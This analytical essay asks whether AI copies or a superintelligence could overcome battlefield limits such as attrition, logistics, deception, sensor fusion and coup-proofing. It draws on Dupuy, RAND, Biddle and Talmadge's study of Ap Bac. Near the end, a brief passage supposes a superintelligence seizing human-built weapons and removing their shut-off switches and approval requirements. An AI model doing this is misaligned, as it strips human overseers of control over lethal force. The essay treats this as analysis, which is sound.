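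Mines and obstacles can force a dispersed army to concentrate. A buried mine works without a crew, a radio or any information about the attacker's plan. If an attacking force clears one lane through a minefield, its vehicles must pass through in single file. A hundred vehicles at 50-metre intervals form a column 5 kilometres long, which takes half an hour to pass a given point at 10 kilometres an hour. The defender knows where the lane is and can shell it without seeing each vehicle. More lanes would shorten the queue, but each needs more clearing equipment, and a river may have only a few places suitable for a bridge.

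Drones can fly over mines and rivers, but they are subject to the limits on energy and payload. Expendable ground machines could drive into a minefield to set it off, but this uses up a machine for each mine detonated, which is a poor exchange if the mines are cheaper.

### Machines without fear

Dupuy thought that troops dispersed out of fear. If so, the physical argument may not apply to machines, which feel none. In a 1989 paper quoted by The Dupuy Institute, he wrote that 17th-century soldiers began to spread out without official approval because they sensed they were nearing the limit of what men can stand. The French army of 1914 fits this account. Dupuy and colleagues say its tactics caused huge losses until the reactions of troops, as well as commanders, forced a change. In an army of machines, only the commander would react to such losses.

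Lawrence's data fit the 17th-century part of the story less well, since they show roughly constant dispersion until 1815. But they cover only the width of a formation, so they could miss troops who spread out in depth. Whatever human soldiers felt, area fire would still give a commander a reason to disperse fearless machines.

Robots' expendability matters more than their fearlessness because it lets a commander accept more losses. The Dupuy Institute's *How Robot Swarms Might Change Future Combat* discusses Scharre's argument that swarms could make mass decisive again. Scharre was replying to the writer Shmuel Shmuel, who argued that the computing power behind robotic vehicles would also let old-fashioned anti-aircraft guns shoot swarms down cheaply. Scharre agreed that drones were vulnerable to these guns but thought that drones in large numbers could still restore mass. The institute concluded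 that cheap robots might do so by reinforcing human units.

Suppose that 300 machines cross 600 metres of open ground at 6 metres a second, against ten guns that each destroy one machine every five seconds. The crossing takes 100 seconds, so the guns destroy 200 machines and 100 get through. If 600 attack together, the guns still destroy 200, but 400 get through. Doubling the attack quadruples the number that arrive, because the guns are already firing as fast as they can. A commander whose machines are cheap might accept losing 200 to get 400 through.

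The defender could counter the larger attack with better aiming or artillery. If better aiming lets each of the ten guns destroy a machine every second, they could in principle destroy all 600 with time to spare. Artillery shells landing at random across the field destroy about the same share of either force, so they destroy about twice as many machines when 600 attack as when 300 do. Greater numbers therefore help the attacker against aimed fire that the defender cannot increase quickly, but they do not reduce the share of machines lost to area fire.

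Napoleon accepted a similar trade with human soldiers. Dupuy and colleagues say that heavy casualties lowered the quality of his army, so he relied more on massed attacks and less on skilful manoeuvre. Winning armies lost about 9% of their troops in a day of battle around 1795 and 15% around 1812. Part of the increase came from his enemies learning his methods, so massing does not explain all of it.

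Every destroyed machine has to be replaced, and losses would be heavy even if no machines were deliberately wasted. The Dupuy Institute's *Attrition In Future Land Combat* (2017) gives Dupuy's average daily loss rates as 1.8% for a brigade, 8% for a battalion and 21% for a company. Smaller units have higher rates partly because a larger share of their members are near the enemy. At 21% a day, a company without replacements would have less than a third of its strength after five days. A force that accepted heavier losses by attacking in the open would shrink faster.

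The software in a lost machine costs almost nothing to copy, but the machine has to come from a factory. If each of the 200 destroyed machines weighed 50 kilograms, their replacements would weigh 10 tonnes. Ten such attacks in a day would require 100 tonnes of replacements, or 20 loads for a 5-tonne truck, not counting ammunition, fuel or batteries. Ground robots weighing half a tonne each would need 200 loads. Human armies recover some of their losses, because many wounded soldiers return to duty and workshops repair damaged tanks or strip them for parts. An army that treated its machines as disposable would not have to recover them, but it would have to bring forward a complete replacement for each one it lost.

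Those replacements have to cross the same ground as the attackers. The Dupuy Institute warned in 2017 that long-range precision weapons could raise losses among supporting troops, and drones in Ukraine have since made supply roads far behind the front dangerous. A superintelligence could send its trucks by different routes, at different times and in small groups. But if those precautions cut deliveries from 100 tonnes a day to 50, the army could mount only five massed attacks a day instead of ten.

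## The case that missing information is the binding limit

A machine gun hidden in one of ten woods can stop an attack, and a planner who has seen nothing in any of them cannot work out which wood hides it by thinking harder. People who believe the limits are informational think war is normally like this. Copies of an AI would lack the same facts, so they would have to advance as if any wood might hold a gun, much as human platoons do.

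The argument also matters for the exception Biddle allowed, a weapon that can reliably find and destroy any target. Guided weapons have made targets easier to destroy, so the exception now depends largely on whether armies can still hide.

### War when thinking is no longer scarce

The main text for this position is *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), which Zachary Burdette and six colleagues wrote for the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation. They asked what would happen to war if AI removed human brainpower as a bottleneck. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, they divided war into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. In each, they considered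 what would still limit an army.

They advised the US military to use AI for mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience. Missing information explains the advice on deception and mission command. They expect hiding to remain possible, and they expect mission command to survive because headquarters and front-line units would still know different things. They call the work a conceptual framework and a preliminary assessment, and it contains no measurement of how well AI hides or finds forces in the field.

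### How AI could help an army hide

Strategists have long predicted that military forces would no longer be able to hide. *The Illusion of Transparency*, an article on the war in Ukraine, traces the idea back more than a century to the Italian air-power theorist Giulio Douhet. Around 2000, the American admiral Bill Owens expected that commanders would soon see everything of military significance in a combat zone. More recently, Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms control negotiator, warned that widespread sensors and big-data analysis might expose even mobile missiles and submarines, according to the Arms Control Association's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*.

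Militaries have become better at finding targets. New America's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025) describes the spread of cheap and expensive precision munitions guided by military and commercial sensors. The RAND paper nevertheless argues that AI might thicken the fog of war, because forces trying to hide can use it too. It describes "fog of war machines", systems that would plan deception as other software plans logistics. These would direct physical and electronic decoys, generate false radio traffic and move troops when satellites were out of view. They would also deliberately reveal some real forces if that made the overall picture more confusing to the enemy.

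Timing alone can hide a good deal of movement. Suppose a satellite can see a road for 10 minutes in every 90. During the other 80, trucks travelling at 20 kilometres an hour can move nearly 27 kilometres between hiding places. If the enemy has six such satellites, evenly spaced, the gap shrinks to five minutes and the trucks can move only 1.7 kilometres. Better planning helps the hider find the gaps, but the enemy can close them by adding satellites.

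Edward Geist, one of the RAND authors, had already developed the idea of a fog of war machine in *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019). He and Blumenthal argued that armies had made poor use of deception because they planned it haphazardly. British planners in the Second World War worked rather like students preparing a hoax, yet they persuaded the Germans to expect the main Allied landing at Pas-de-Calais instead of Normandy. Commanders also hesitated to commit troops and equipment to a trick the enemy might see through.

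AI could make such tricks more systematic. In a generative adversarial network, one program produces fakes while another tries to detect them, and each improves by competing with the other. Geist and Blumenthal suggested that this technique, which can produce convincing fake photographs, could also generate false sensor signatures of military equipment. A hider can fill the battlefield with signals that fit no story, so that neither analysts nor software can make sense of them, rather than making the enemy believe a particular story as the British did.

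The hider also starts with better data. It knows where its own forces are and can record how they look to every kind of sensor, while the finder has to learn from incomplete and possibly false observations. Software that detects fakes needs genuine examples, and the hider can spoil these by adding fake features to its real radio traffic. A superintelligence would face the same disadvantage when trying to find an enemy, but would have the advantage when hiding its own machines.

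Tucker (2026), in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, reported that some officials consider the information environment much less transparent than in the past and expect AI to make it worse. Scharre expects AI to make battlefields more transparent overall, but he thinks this will make camouflage and decoys more valuable.

### The claim that sensor fusion is NP-hard

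The RAND paper supports its case with a result from computer science. An army with many sensors has to combine their reports into one picture, which is called information fusion. Suppose two sensors each report ten vehicles. A program has to match each report from the first sensor with the report from the second that describes the same vehicle, and there are 3,628,800 ways to pair them. A third sensor also reporting ten vehicles raises the number of possible matchings to about 13 trillion.

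Fast methods can find the best pairing of two lists without trying every possibility. A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. With three or more lists, the general problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving every case would also give fast methods for a huge class of other difficult problems. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists, though this is unproven. According to ScienceBlog's summary of the RAND argument, no amount of processing power guarantees an answer quickly enough to matter.

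That claim goes further than the mathematics supports. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases as problems grow, and implies little about the cases that usually arise. Finding the shortest route through a set of points is also NP-hard, yet in 2006 researchers found the provably shortest route through 85,900 points. Practical problems often have structure that rules out most possibilities. On a battlefield, for example, a truck seen a minute ago cannot now be 20 kilometres away. If the ten vehicles stand in five well-separated pairs, so that a program could confuse each vehicle only with its neighbour, there are only 32 ways to match two sensors' reports.

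A finder often doesn't need the best answer. If a shell has a lethal radius of 20 metres, an estimate of the target's position that is off by 5 metres may be good enough, and it hardly matters which of two adjacent tanks produced which radar return.

Geist and Blumenthal make a better version of the argument. They accept that current fusion systems work fairly well where there is little noise or clutter, but say that performance drops quickly in harder conditions. Because exact solutions take too long to compute, these systems rely on approximations that are sometimes wrong. An enemy could arrange its forces and decoys to trigger those errors, so how well the systems perform in typical cases matters less.

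To do this, the enemy has to know a lot about the finder's software. A separate RAND report on attacks that hide objects from AI found them less dangerous to the US military than academic research implied, because they require this knowledge and are hard to carry out in the real world. Cheaper, simpler techniques often worked better. Combining different kinds of sensor reduced the risk further, since a pattern that fools a camera may not fool a radar. A superintelligence might get the necessary knowledge by stealing the software or by watching how the finder reacted to different decoys. Even then, it would be relying on flaws in one particular system, which the finder could repair.

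### Ambiguity that computation cannot remove

The argument for an informational limit does not need NP-hardness. A finder with unlimited computing power would still be stuck if two different situations produced the same data. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. Suppose one in ten tank-shaped objects is a real tank and the rest are decoys, so the odds that any one is real are 1 to 9. If a tank is twice as likely as a decoy to produce a certain heat reading, that reading changes the odds to 2 to 9, a probability of about 18%. Five such independent readings raise the probability to 78%, and ten raise it above 99%. But if decoys give the same readings as tanks, the ratio is 1, and the odds are still 1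 to 9 after a thousand readings.

Decoys can therefore protect an army even when the enemy sees everything on the field. If the attacker added 300 decoys that no sensor could tell from its 100 visible vehicles, the defender would have to choose targets at random. The defender's 50 guided weapons would then destroy only about 10 real vehicles on average, instead of about 40.

Perfect decoys are rare, however. A decoy may have to move, give off heat, leave tracks and send radio messages, and one that copies a tank in every respect costs nearly as much as a tank. Missing activity can also expose a decoy. An inflatable tank needs no fuel, so an observer who noticed that no fuel trucks visited it might guess it was fake. The hider could send fake fuel trucks as well, but each addition makes the deception more expensive.

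An enemy can also be unpredictable without hiding anything. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, notes that opponents in war learn to vary their choices, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. If a commander tosses a coin to choose between two roads, no intelligence can predict the result more than half the time. Weisiger's historical example is the German attack on France in 1940, which relied on deceiving the Allies about its main direction. If the French and British had recognized the plan sooner, they might have cut off and encircled the attacking army. A superintelligence might have identified this plan as the best available gamble, but the attack could still have failed.

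Choosing a road by coin toss hides the choice only until bridging equipment and ammunition begin to move towards that road, because the enemy can observe the movement. How soon the enemy notices depends on its sensors, and how much it can do in response depends on how quickly its reserves can move.

### Friction

In *On War*, published after his death in 1831, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz used "friction" for the many small difficulties that separate real war from war on paper. He compared them to the troubles of a traveller who expects to finish a journey before nightfall but finds no fresh horses at the next stop, then bad roads and darkness. Each difficulty is minor, but nobody can foresee all of them. Dupuy later applied the term to large armies.

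The American defence analyst Barry Watts argued in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* (1996) that better technology would not eliminate friction. Part of it comes from people's physical and mental limits, and AI copies would avoid much of that. Watts thought friction also arises because the relevant information is scattered across places, times and minds. Copies that could communicate could pool their observations, but no sensor can record a decision the enemy commander has not yet made.

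Watts's remaining source of friction is that combat is nonlinear, meaning that small differences can have very large effects. Suppose the error in a battle forecast doubles every hour. A superintelligence that measured the starting position a thousand times more accurately would gain only about ten hours of useful prediction. Nobody has established how fast such errors grow in battle, so the ten hours are only an illustration. But if the errors grow at anything like that rate, even a vast improvement in information would make long plans only a little more reliable. Ten hours could still be enough to win a local battle, and the planner could update its forecast as new reports came in.

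AI may also add friction. An article in War on the Rocks describes a RAND study of deterrence in which players had to consider how both the enemy's people and its AI would perceive them, and whether their own AI might misread human intentions. According to the article, designers can probably never fully remove this unpredictability, because machine learning depends on past data and war keeps producing new situations. A superintelligence would presumably handle new situations much better than the systems the article discusses, but it would still meet enemy weapons and tactics that nobody had seen before.

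### Prediction, data and judgment

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay treated AI as an easy source of prediction, which they defined as using available data to fill in missing data. Making a decision also takes judgment about which outcomes are worth pursuing and what is worth giving up for them. When prediction becomes easy, good data and sound judgment become more valuable, because predictions are of little use without them, and an enemy has more reason to corrupt the data.

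Military data is poor. *AI for Military Decision Making* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that commanders struggle to get accurate information even about their own forces, and that deception and sensor placement skew what they do get. The scarcity of combat data also limits how well an AI can learn to predict combat. Language models learn from trillions of words, whereas Lawrence's database of battles contained about 600 engagements.

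CSET suggests that traditional intelligence methods may work better in such cases, because analysts draw on a richer understanding of the context. This is a stronger objection to the AI systems that armies now use than to a superintelligence, which would understand context at least as well as the analysts. It could also learn from physics, engineering and simulated battles. But a simulation contains only what its designer knows or assumes, so it cannot show where the enemy has put its mines. Geist and Blumenthal likewise argue that, in fusion systems, wrong assumptions lead even a superintelligent AI to wrong conclusions.

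The claim about judgment is harder to apply. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), Lindsay argues that judgment, which for him includes goals, values and meanings, remains as much a human function as it was in the Bronze Age. He also puts the chance of artificial general intelligence close to zero, in which case the question of what a superintelligence could do in battle never arises. If he is wrong about that, a superintelligence would probably judge tactical trade-offs better than a human officer. A government might still have to tell it how many civilian deaths a bridge was worth, but the government could settle many such questions before the fighting began.

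### Whether the limit would bind the enemy harder

Even if a superintelligence could not see everything, it might see far more than its enemy, partly by gathering more information. To locate a machine gun, a human commander may have to risk soldiers to draw its fire, while an army of machines could send a cheap robot. The gun would reveal its position if it fired, and otherwise the robot would get closer. An enemy who understood this would use a mine or a cheaper weapon against the robot instead, so the method would not always work, but no soldiers would die in the attempt.

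Searching a large area requires machines as well as intelligence. A drone that flies at 20 metres a second and can examine a strip 500 metres wide covers 36 square kilometres an hour, so 28 of them could search a 1,000-square-kilometre battlefield once an hour. Searching it every five minutes would take more than 330 drones in the air at once, plus others to cover for recharging and losses. They would still miss much of what lay under trees or inside buildings. Missing information is therefore partly a physical limit, because an army has to build, power and protect the sensors that would supply it.

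A superintelligence could also infer more from each observation. Many facts that seem to be missing are present in the data, but are spread over thousands of reports that a human staff has no time to compare. For example, comparing reports might show that a tank never receives fuel and is therefore probably an inflatable decoy. Nobody knows how much of an army's missing information could be recovered this way. A superintelligence might also reason about war in ways that humans cannot follow, as Zweibelson expects, but it still could not tell a real tank from a decoy without data that differed between the two.

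A superintelligence might gain its greatest advantage from deception. It could track everything the enemy had seen, estimate what enemy commanders believed and choose the next false signal accordingly. A human staff facing this would have the informational problem in its worst form. Weisiger grants that AI monitoring might make a battlefield effectively transparent. If only one side had it, the other would be fighting nearly blind. If both sides had equally capable AIs, both would hide well, and each would again know more about its own forces than about the enemy's.

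Deception works best on an enemy's decisions about where to send reserves. It helps attacking troops much less in the last few hundred metres of their advance, because even a badly deceived army keeps its minefields, its artillery can shell a likely approach on suspicion, and its machine-gunners can shoot at what crosses the field in front of them without knowing the wider plan. The Germans misjudged where the main Allied landing would come in June 1944, but the troops who landed on Omaha Beach still had to advance under fire from its defenders.

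## Why many armies fail to execute combined arms

Firepower, terrain and missing information affect every army, so they cannot explain why one army manages combined arms and another with similar weapons does not. Researchers have looked for the cause in politics, culture, schooling and wealth. AI copies would be free of some of these causes, but not all.

Talmadge (2011), in *Explaining Military Effectiveness*, lists three things an army must do to fight well: keep its units together under fire, master basic tactics such as handling weapons and using the ground for cover, and carry out complex operations, which need both initiative from junior leaders and coordination between different parts of the army. Combined arms is a complex operation, so an army can fail at it because its infantry and artillery cannot coordinate, but also because its soldiers hide or cannot shoot accurately.

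### Rulers who fear their own officers

Coup-proofing means organising an army so that its officers cannot overthrow the ruler. Talmadge argues in *The Dictator's Army* (2015) that authoritarian regimes under serious threat of a coup squander their military power by coup-proofing. Regimes that don't face that threat and have ambitions abroad are more likely to run their armies as democracies often do.

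Rulers who fear a coup promote officers for loyalty and may dismiss the most capable, who would be the most dangerous plotters. They ban large exercises, which could hide preparations for a coup, so infantry, tanks and artillery never practise together. They make tactical decisions themselves and divide the remaining authority among several commanders, so that none controls enough troops to seize power. They discourage officers from talking to one another and use informers to watch them. Neighbouring units then struggle to share warnings or agree when to attack.

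Talmadge tested the argument on North and South Vietnam, which had similar populations, incomes and colonial histories. Neither was a democracy, and politicians in both constantly interfered with their armies. South Vietnam also received a huge amount of American aid.

In South Vietnam, President Ngo Dinh Diem's supporters ran a secret party with informers at every level of the army, and some generals hesitated to plan operations with their own staffs. A battalion commander could receive conflicting orders from his division and the local military region, and the safest response was to do nothing. A later president, Nguyen Van Thieu, discouraged his commanders from meeting. One general recalled that Thieu was "all the time afraid of a government by the generals".

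The North had political officers in almost every unit, but it promoted officers mainly on merit, trained its soldiers hard and let field commanders make decisions. After a battle, soldiers and officers met to discuss what they had done badly.

On 2 January 1963, about 1,200 South Vietnamese troops attacked some 350 communist fighters near the hamlet of Ap Bac, in the Mekong Delta. The attackers had helicopters, artillery and 13 armoured personnel carriers, with aircraft on call. The defenders had rifles, a few machine guns and one mortar with three rounds. The South Vietnamese planned to land an infantry battalion by helicopter to the north while two task forces of the Civil Guard, a provincial force, closed in from the south. The carriers would attack from the south-west.

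The defenders had dug hidden foxholes along the canals and staked out each automatic weapon's field of fire. They let the Civil Guard come within 30 yards before they fired, and the Civil Guard stopped. Colonel Bui Dinh Dam, who commanded the division and had drawn up the plan, ordered it forward three times. It did not move because its commander, Major Lam Quang Tho, did not answer to Dam. Tho was also the province chief and reported to the interior department, an arrangement that let Diem keep his forces divided. Tho apparently did not want to lose troops he needed to govern the province. One of his task force commanders asked at least three times to attack, and Tho refused each time.

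Tho also controlled the armoured carriers, because Diem did not want any division commander to have armour. Their captain, whom American advisers had considered aggressive, delayed crossing a canal to wait for Tho's approval. When the carriers finally attacked, they came up one at a time, and their gunners failed to suppress the defenders while the infantry dismounted. One task force had left its artillery observers at base, and nobody corrected the fire when shells fell wide.

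Later that day, Dam wanted to drop paratroops to the east, across the communist defenders' escape route. Dam's superior, whom Diem had told to avoid heavy casualties, sent them to the west instead. They jumped just before dusk and missed their target by more than half a mile, and many landed in front of the defenders. The defenders withdrew to the east during the night.

Dam and the task force commander already knew what to do but lacked the authority to do it, so smarter commanders at the front would not have been enough to save this attack. The carrier crews did lack skill, but Talmadge attributes this to politics too, because most of their training had consisted of parades for the president.

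Chance also played a part. Fog delayed the helicopters, an American adviser chose a landing zone within range of hidden guns, and a concussion put the carriers' captain out of action for 20 minutes. The number of dead is not evidence of a rout either. Talmadge gives estimates of 63 South Vietnamese and about 100 communists killed, although one South Vietnamese general put his own side's casualties at around 400.

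South Vietnam's 1st Division is a useful comparison because it came from the same country and culture but had better training and promoted more of its officers for ability. In the Tet Offensive of 1968, about 8,000 communist troops attacked the city of Hue and overran most of its walled fortress. The division's commander, Ngo Quang Truong, held his headquarters in one corner with a few hundred men. He called in battalions from outside the city and retook the airfield and most of the north-western wall. One company used its new anti-tank weapons well because its lieutenant had run extra training on them.

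The division needed help from US Marines with heavier weapons to clear the fortress. Even so, Talmadge judges that over the whole war the division fought about as well as North Vietnamese units. Truong's talent may explain some of this, but an army gets such commanders by promoting officers for ability.

Iraq shows how quickly an army can change. Saddam Hussein restricted the whole army for the first six years of the war with Iran, then lifted most of the restrictions on its Republican Guard in 1986. The Guard soon improved, and in 1988 it won a series of quick battles that ended the war, even though Iran had three times Iraq's population.

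Narang and Talmadge (2018), in *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, used a new data set on wars between states. They found that regimes that coup-proofed their armies, or gave them a large role at home, were substantially less likely to win, even after controlling for regime type and material strength. Earlier researchers had usually counted recent coups, which can mislead because countries avoid coups for different reasons. Neither the United States nor Iraq had had a recent coup when they fought in 1991, but American officers accepted civilian rule, whereas Saddam had purged anyone who might have replaced him.

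If soldiers from the same country can fight much better within about two years of a change in policy, much of the weakness of coup-proofed armies does not come from the limits of human minds. AI copies would probably outfight such an army, but a human army whose ruler trusted it could too.

### Culture and education

Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst, has argued that culture explains much of the poor performance of Arab armies, first in *Arabs at War* and later in *Armies of Sand*. Biddle and Long (2004) summarise the argument in *Democracy and Military Effectiveness*. In a culture of strong deference to authority, junior officers wait for orders and senior officers avoid technical detail. People rarely admit mistakes, so training becomes artificial and the same faults recur. In *Armies of Sand*, Pollack treats schooling as one way recruits acquire these habits, and also attributes some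 of the poor performance to politics and economic underdevelopment.

If Pollack is right, these armies have a coordination limit in the strict sense. A lieutenant who sees a gap in the enemy line does not advance through it, and the general who could order him to learns of the gap too late.

In *Making Military Might*, Brooks (2003) praised the earlier book's ambition but found that conceptual and methodological weaknesses undermined its main findings. Culture is also hard to separate from politics when the same governments coup-proofed their armies. The Republican Guard is one of the few cases where this is possible, since its culture stayed the same while its performance changed. Culture may still have limited how far the Guard could improve, but it did not prevent a large improvement.

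### Schooling, coups and wealth in the battle data

Biddle and the political scientist Stephen Long tested several explanations against one another. They started from a US Army database of battles that Dupuy's organisation had compiled, removed the duplicates and kept 381 battles fought since 1900, of which 223 had complete data. They measured performance by the loss exchange ratio, which is the attacker's casualties divided by the defender's.

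They then used regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding the others constant. The factors were the numbers of troops, tanks, aircraft and guns; democracy; average years of schooling; coups in the five years before the war; and each country's main religion, as a rough stand-in for culture.

Material factors and democracy together explained only 4% of the variation in losses. Adding schooling, coups and culture raised this to 42%. If Biddle and Long used natural logarithms, as is usual, attackers with more recent coups than their opponents lost about 49% more soldiers per enemy casualty than if neither side had the advantage. An attacker whose people averaged six years of school, against the defender's four, lost about 11% fewer than if the two had been equal. Democracy seemed to help until the model included schooling, coups and culture. It then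 seemed to do harm, and this effect was larger and statistically stronger than the earlier benefit.

Culture accounted for most of the improvement. Without it, the model explained only 8% of the variation, and schooling no longer had a statistically significant effect, though the effect of coups remained. Yet the two most influential cultural pairings came from very few countries: the United States against Japan and North Korea, and Israel against its Arab opponents. Biddle and Long could not rule out that some other trait of these countries was the cause.

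The data are also rough. In 1984, military historians checked 159 entries in the original database and judged 67% of them wrong. The Army later corrected the known errors, but Biddle and Long checked 33 entries themselves and found six that were off by at least a fifth. They argue that random errors are more likely to hide a real effect than to create a false one. The database also does not record how the armies fought, which is a more serious limitation for the question of combined arms. It can show that better-educated countries lost fewer soldiers, but not whether they did so by coordinating their infantry and artillery.

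Biddle and Long did not include wealth in their model, although rich countries also tend to have more schooling and fewer coups. In 2010 the political scientist Michael Beckley added income per head to the same model. The richer side tended to do better, soldier for soldier. Schooling and the two influential cultural pairings were no longer statistically significant, but coups still were.

Wealth can affect coordination through training. Soviet T-62 tank engines reportedly wore out after 500 hours or less, so the army kept its tanks in storage and brought them out for exercises only once or twice a year. Crews who seldom drive their tanks get little practice at attacking alongside infantry.

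However, wealth does not explain the difference between North and South Vietnam or the sudden improvement of the Republican Guard. *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (2013) also found that relative military capability predicts victory in war more powerfully and consistently than wealth or democracy. This does not contradict Beckley, because a large army can win a war while losing more soldiers than its enemy.

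Ryan Grauer and Michael Horowitz (2012) tested the modern system more directly, by asking whether armies that used it were more likely to win. They were, which supports Biddle's claim that the system helps, but it predicted victory no better than traditional explanations such as regime and resources.

The explanations also overlap, because a country's politics and wealth help determine whether its army can learn the method. Grauer and Horowitz, like Biddle and Long, used recent coups to measure relations between rulers and their armies. They called for better measures, since this one misses regimes like Saddam's. Distrust between rulers and their armies may therefore matter more than either study found.

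### Which causes AI copies would lack

The causes of failure can be cognitive, motivational, political or material, and Ap Bac had examples of each.

| Kind of cause | Example at Ap Bac | Would AI copies have the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive (skill, speed, attention) | The carriers attacked one at a time without suppressing the defenders | Much less, once one team had learned to do it |
| Motivational (fear, self-interest) | Soldiers hid in ditches and fired without aiming | They need not feel fear, but their assignments could still conflict |
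| Political (distrust between ruler and army) | Dam had no authority over the Civil Guard or the carriers | Yes, if whoever controlled them distrusted them |
| Material (equipment, wealth, terrain) | Canals and flooded rice paddies obstructed the attack | Yes |

Copying trained AIs would remove most shortages of skill, so a country's lack of educated recruits would matter much less, as would a lack of time to train new brigades, which Ukraine faced before its 2023 counteroffensive. The first team of AIs would still have to learn from combat or from a simulation realistic enough to replace it.

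It is less clear whether a superintelligence could overcome problems of motivation. A machine need not be afraid, but fear alone does not explain Tho's reluctance to attack. He had to govern a province as well as fight a battle, and he protected the troops he needed to govern. A copy of a superintelligence with orders to hold a province might also refuse to lend its machines to a neighbouring copy, even if both wanted the same side to win. To avoid this, the copies would need an agreed way to weigh assignments against each other, or a superior who could settle disputes quickly.

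Intelligence cannot immediately make up for material shortages. If a superintelligence had tanks whose engines wore out after 500 hours, it could practise in simulation and save the engines for battle, but it would still run out of working tanks sooner than an army with more durable engines.

No study has measured how much of the shortfall each kind of cause explains. Politics seems to cause much of it in the armies that Talmadge describes as worst run, because rulers' distrust of their armies also weakens skill and motivation. AI copies fighting against those armies would benefit from weaknesses that rulers had created on purpose. An army that its government trusts has fewer such weaknesses, so the AI copies' advantage would depend more on how far they could exceed good human skill and speed.

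### Whether rulers would trust an AI army

AI copies might seem to end the need for coup-proofing, since a program has no personal ambition unless training produces it. Dictators would then gain the most, because they could build a capable army without creating a rival. Shulman's proposal to test one emulation's loyalty and then copy it billions of times would be one way to do this.

But rulers might also have good reasons to distrust such an army. Its software could develop goals its makers did not intend, an enemy could tamper with it, or an official who controlled its updates could use the army to seize power.

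A worried government could restrict an AI army in the same four ways that rulers restrict human ones. It could choose the most obedient model over the one that fought best, forbid large exercises, require human approval for each attack, and limit which copies could communicate. Suppose an officer needs 30 seconds to check a request to fire, and 40 platoons each make ten requests an hour. One officer can check 120 requests an hour, so checking all 400 would take four officers. Those officers would have to coordinate with one another, and the platoons would sometimes have to wait, much as the carriers at Ap Bac waited for Tho.

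Dividing the army would also protect the ruler less if copies of one model commanded the units. Diem could hope that his rival commanders would not all turn against him together, but copies of one model share the same dispositions, so a fault that turned one against the government might turn them all. A cautious government could use different models in different units, but it would then lose some of the easy cooperation it might have expected from identical copies.

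Governments could still supervise software more closely than they can supervise generals. They could record every message without stopping units from talking, and test a copy in thousands of simulated crises before giving it a weapon. The better such tests predicted the copy's behaviour in a real war, the further governments could safely relax the other restrictions. A government that was losing might relax them anyway, as Saddam did with his generals in 1986.

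A superintelligence acting for itself would have no ruler to restrict it. It might restrict its own copies if it feared that experience had changed them or that the enemy had captured and altered some. If it took over weapons that humans had built, it would also have to remove any shut-off switches, approval requirements and separate networks that their owners had installed out of distrust. Until it did, these restrictions would still hamper its army.

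## How large skill differences between armies have been

Analysts can estimate how much better one army fights than another without agreeing on why. Their estimates show how much fighting well has helped armies in practice, and how much of that advantage a larger enemy could offset.

### Calculating a combat effectiveness value

Trevor Dupuy expressed the quality of one force relative to another as a combat effectiveness value, or CEV. Hartley, Posen and colleagues (1991), in *Forecasting Relative Combat Effectiveness*, studied for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment whether anyone could predict these values before a war. They started from Dupuy's formula for the combat power of each side:

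combat power = strength × circumstances × quality

Strength is a count of a side's troops and weapons, with deadlier weapons weighted more heavily. Circumstances include terrain, weather, fortifications, surprise, and whether the side is attacking or defending. Quality covers training, leadership, morale and other human factors.

Nobody has a direct measure of quality, so the calculation works backwards from battles that have already happened. The analyst scores the result by mission success, casualties and ground gained, then works out what ratio of combat power would have produced it. Dividing by the ratio of strength and circumstances leaves the ratio of quality:

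CEV = ratio of combat power implied by the result ÷ ratio of (strength × circumstances)

Suppose an attacker has a strength of 1,200 and a defender has 1,000, but the defender's fortifications multiply its strength by 1.5. The attacker's calculated power is then 0.8 times the defender's. If the attacker still wins by a margin that normally takes a ratio of 1.2, its CEV is 1.2 ÷ 0.8, or 1.5. This means 100 of its soldiers fought as well as 150 of the defender's would have with the same weapons.

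Quality is therefore a residual, the part of the outcome that the model's other factors don't explain. If the fortifications multiplied the defender's strength by only 1.2, the two sides' calculated strengths were equal and the attacker's CEV was 1.2. The rest of the attacker's apparent skill came from overestimating the fortifications.

### Germany against three opponents

Hartley and colleagues calculated CEVs for 56 engagements and longer battles that Germany fought in the two world wars. A CEV above 1 means the Germans fought better than their opponent.

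| Opponent | First World War | Second World War |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.49 | 1.23 |
| United Kingdom | 1.22 | 1.54 |
| Russia or Soviet Union | 3.15 | 2.85 |

Each figure is the average of nine or ten cases, and the individual values vary widely. At Frezenberg Ridge, near Ypres, the German CEV against the British was 2.41 on 8 May 1915 and 0.99 the next day. Neither army could have changed its training overnight, so the difference must come from luck, from which units were fighting or from something the model left out. The Germans also used poison gas around Ypres that spring. Unless the model allowed for the gas, some of its effect is counted as German quality.

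The figure of 0.49 is weak evidence of which army was better at combined arms in 1918. Taken at face value, it means that the Americans, most of whom were new to the war, fought twice as well as the Germans. Hartley and colleagues suggest that the German troops were exhausted and expected to lose, while the Americans were fresh and eager. Machines would not suffer from that sort of exhaustion, so the figure does reflect a human limit.

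It also makes comparisons between Germany's opponents unreliable. The Americans would be 6.4 times as good as the Russians (3.15 ÷ 0.49) only if German quality had stayed constant through the war. The two never fought each other, and the German army that beat the Russians in 1914 was much better than the one the Americans met in 1918.

Hartley and colleagues say they chose engagements because the data were available, and that nine or ten per pair of armies are too few for much confidence. All nine British engagements from the First World War took place in 1915, before the British army had learned to fight a modern offensive. The appendix's British table for the Second World War repeats eight of the nine Soviet values, so readers cannot check the average of 1.54.

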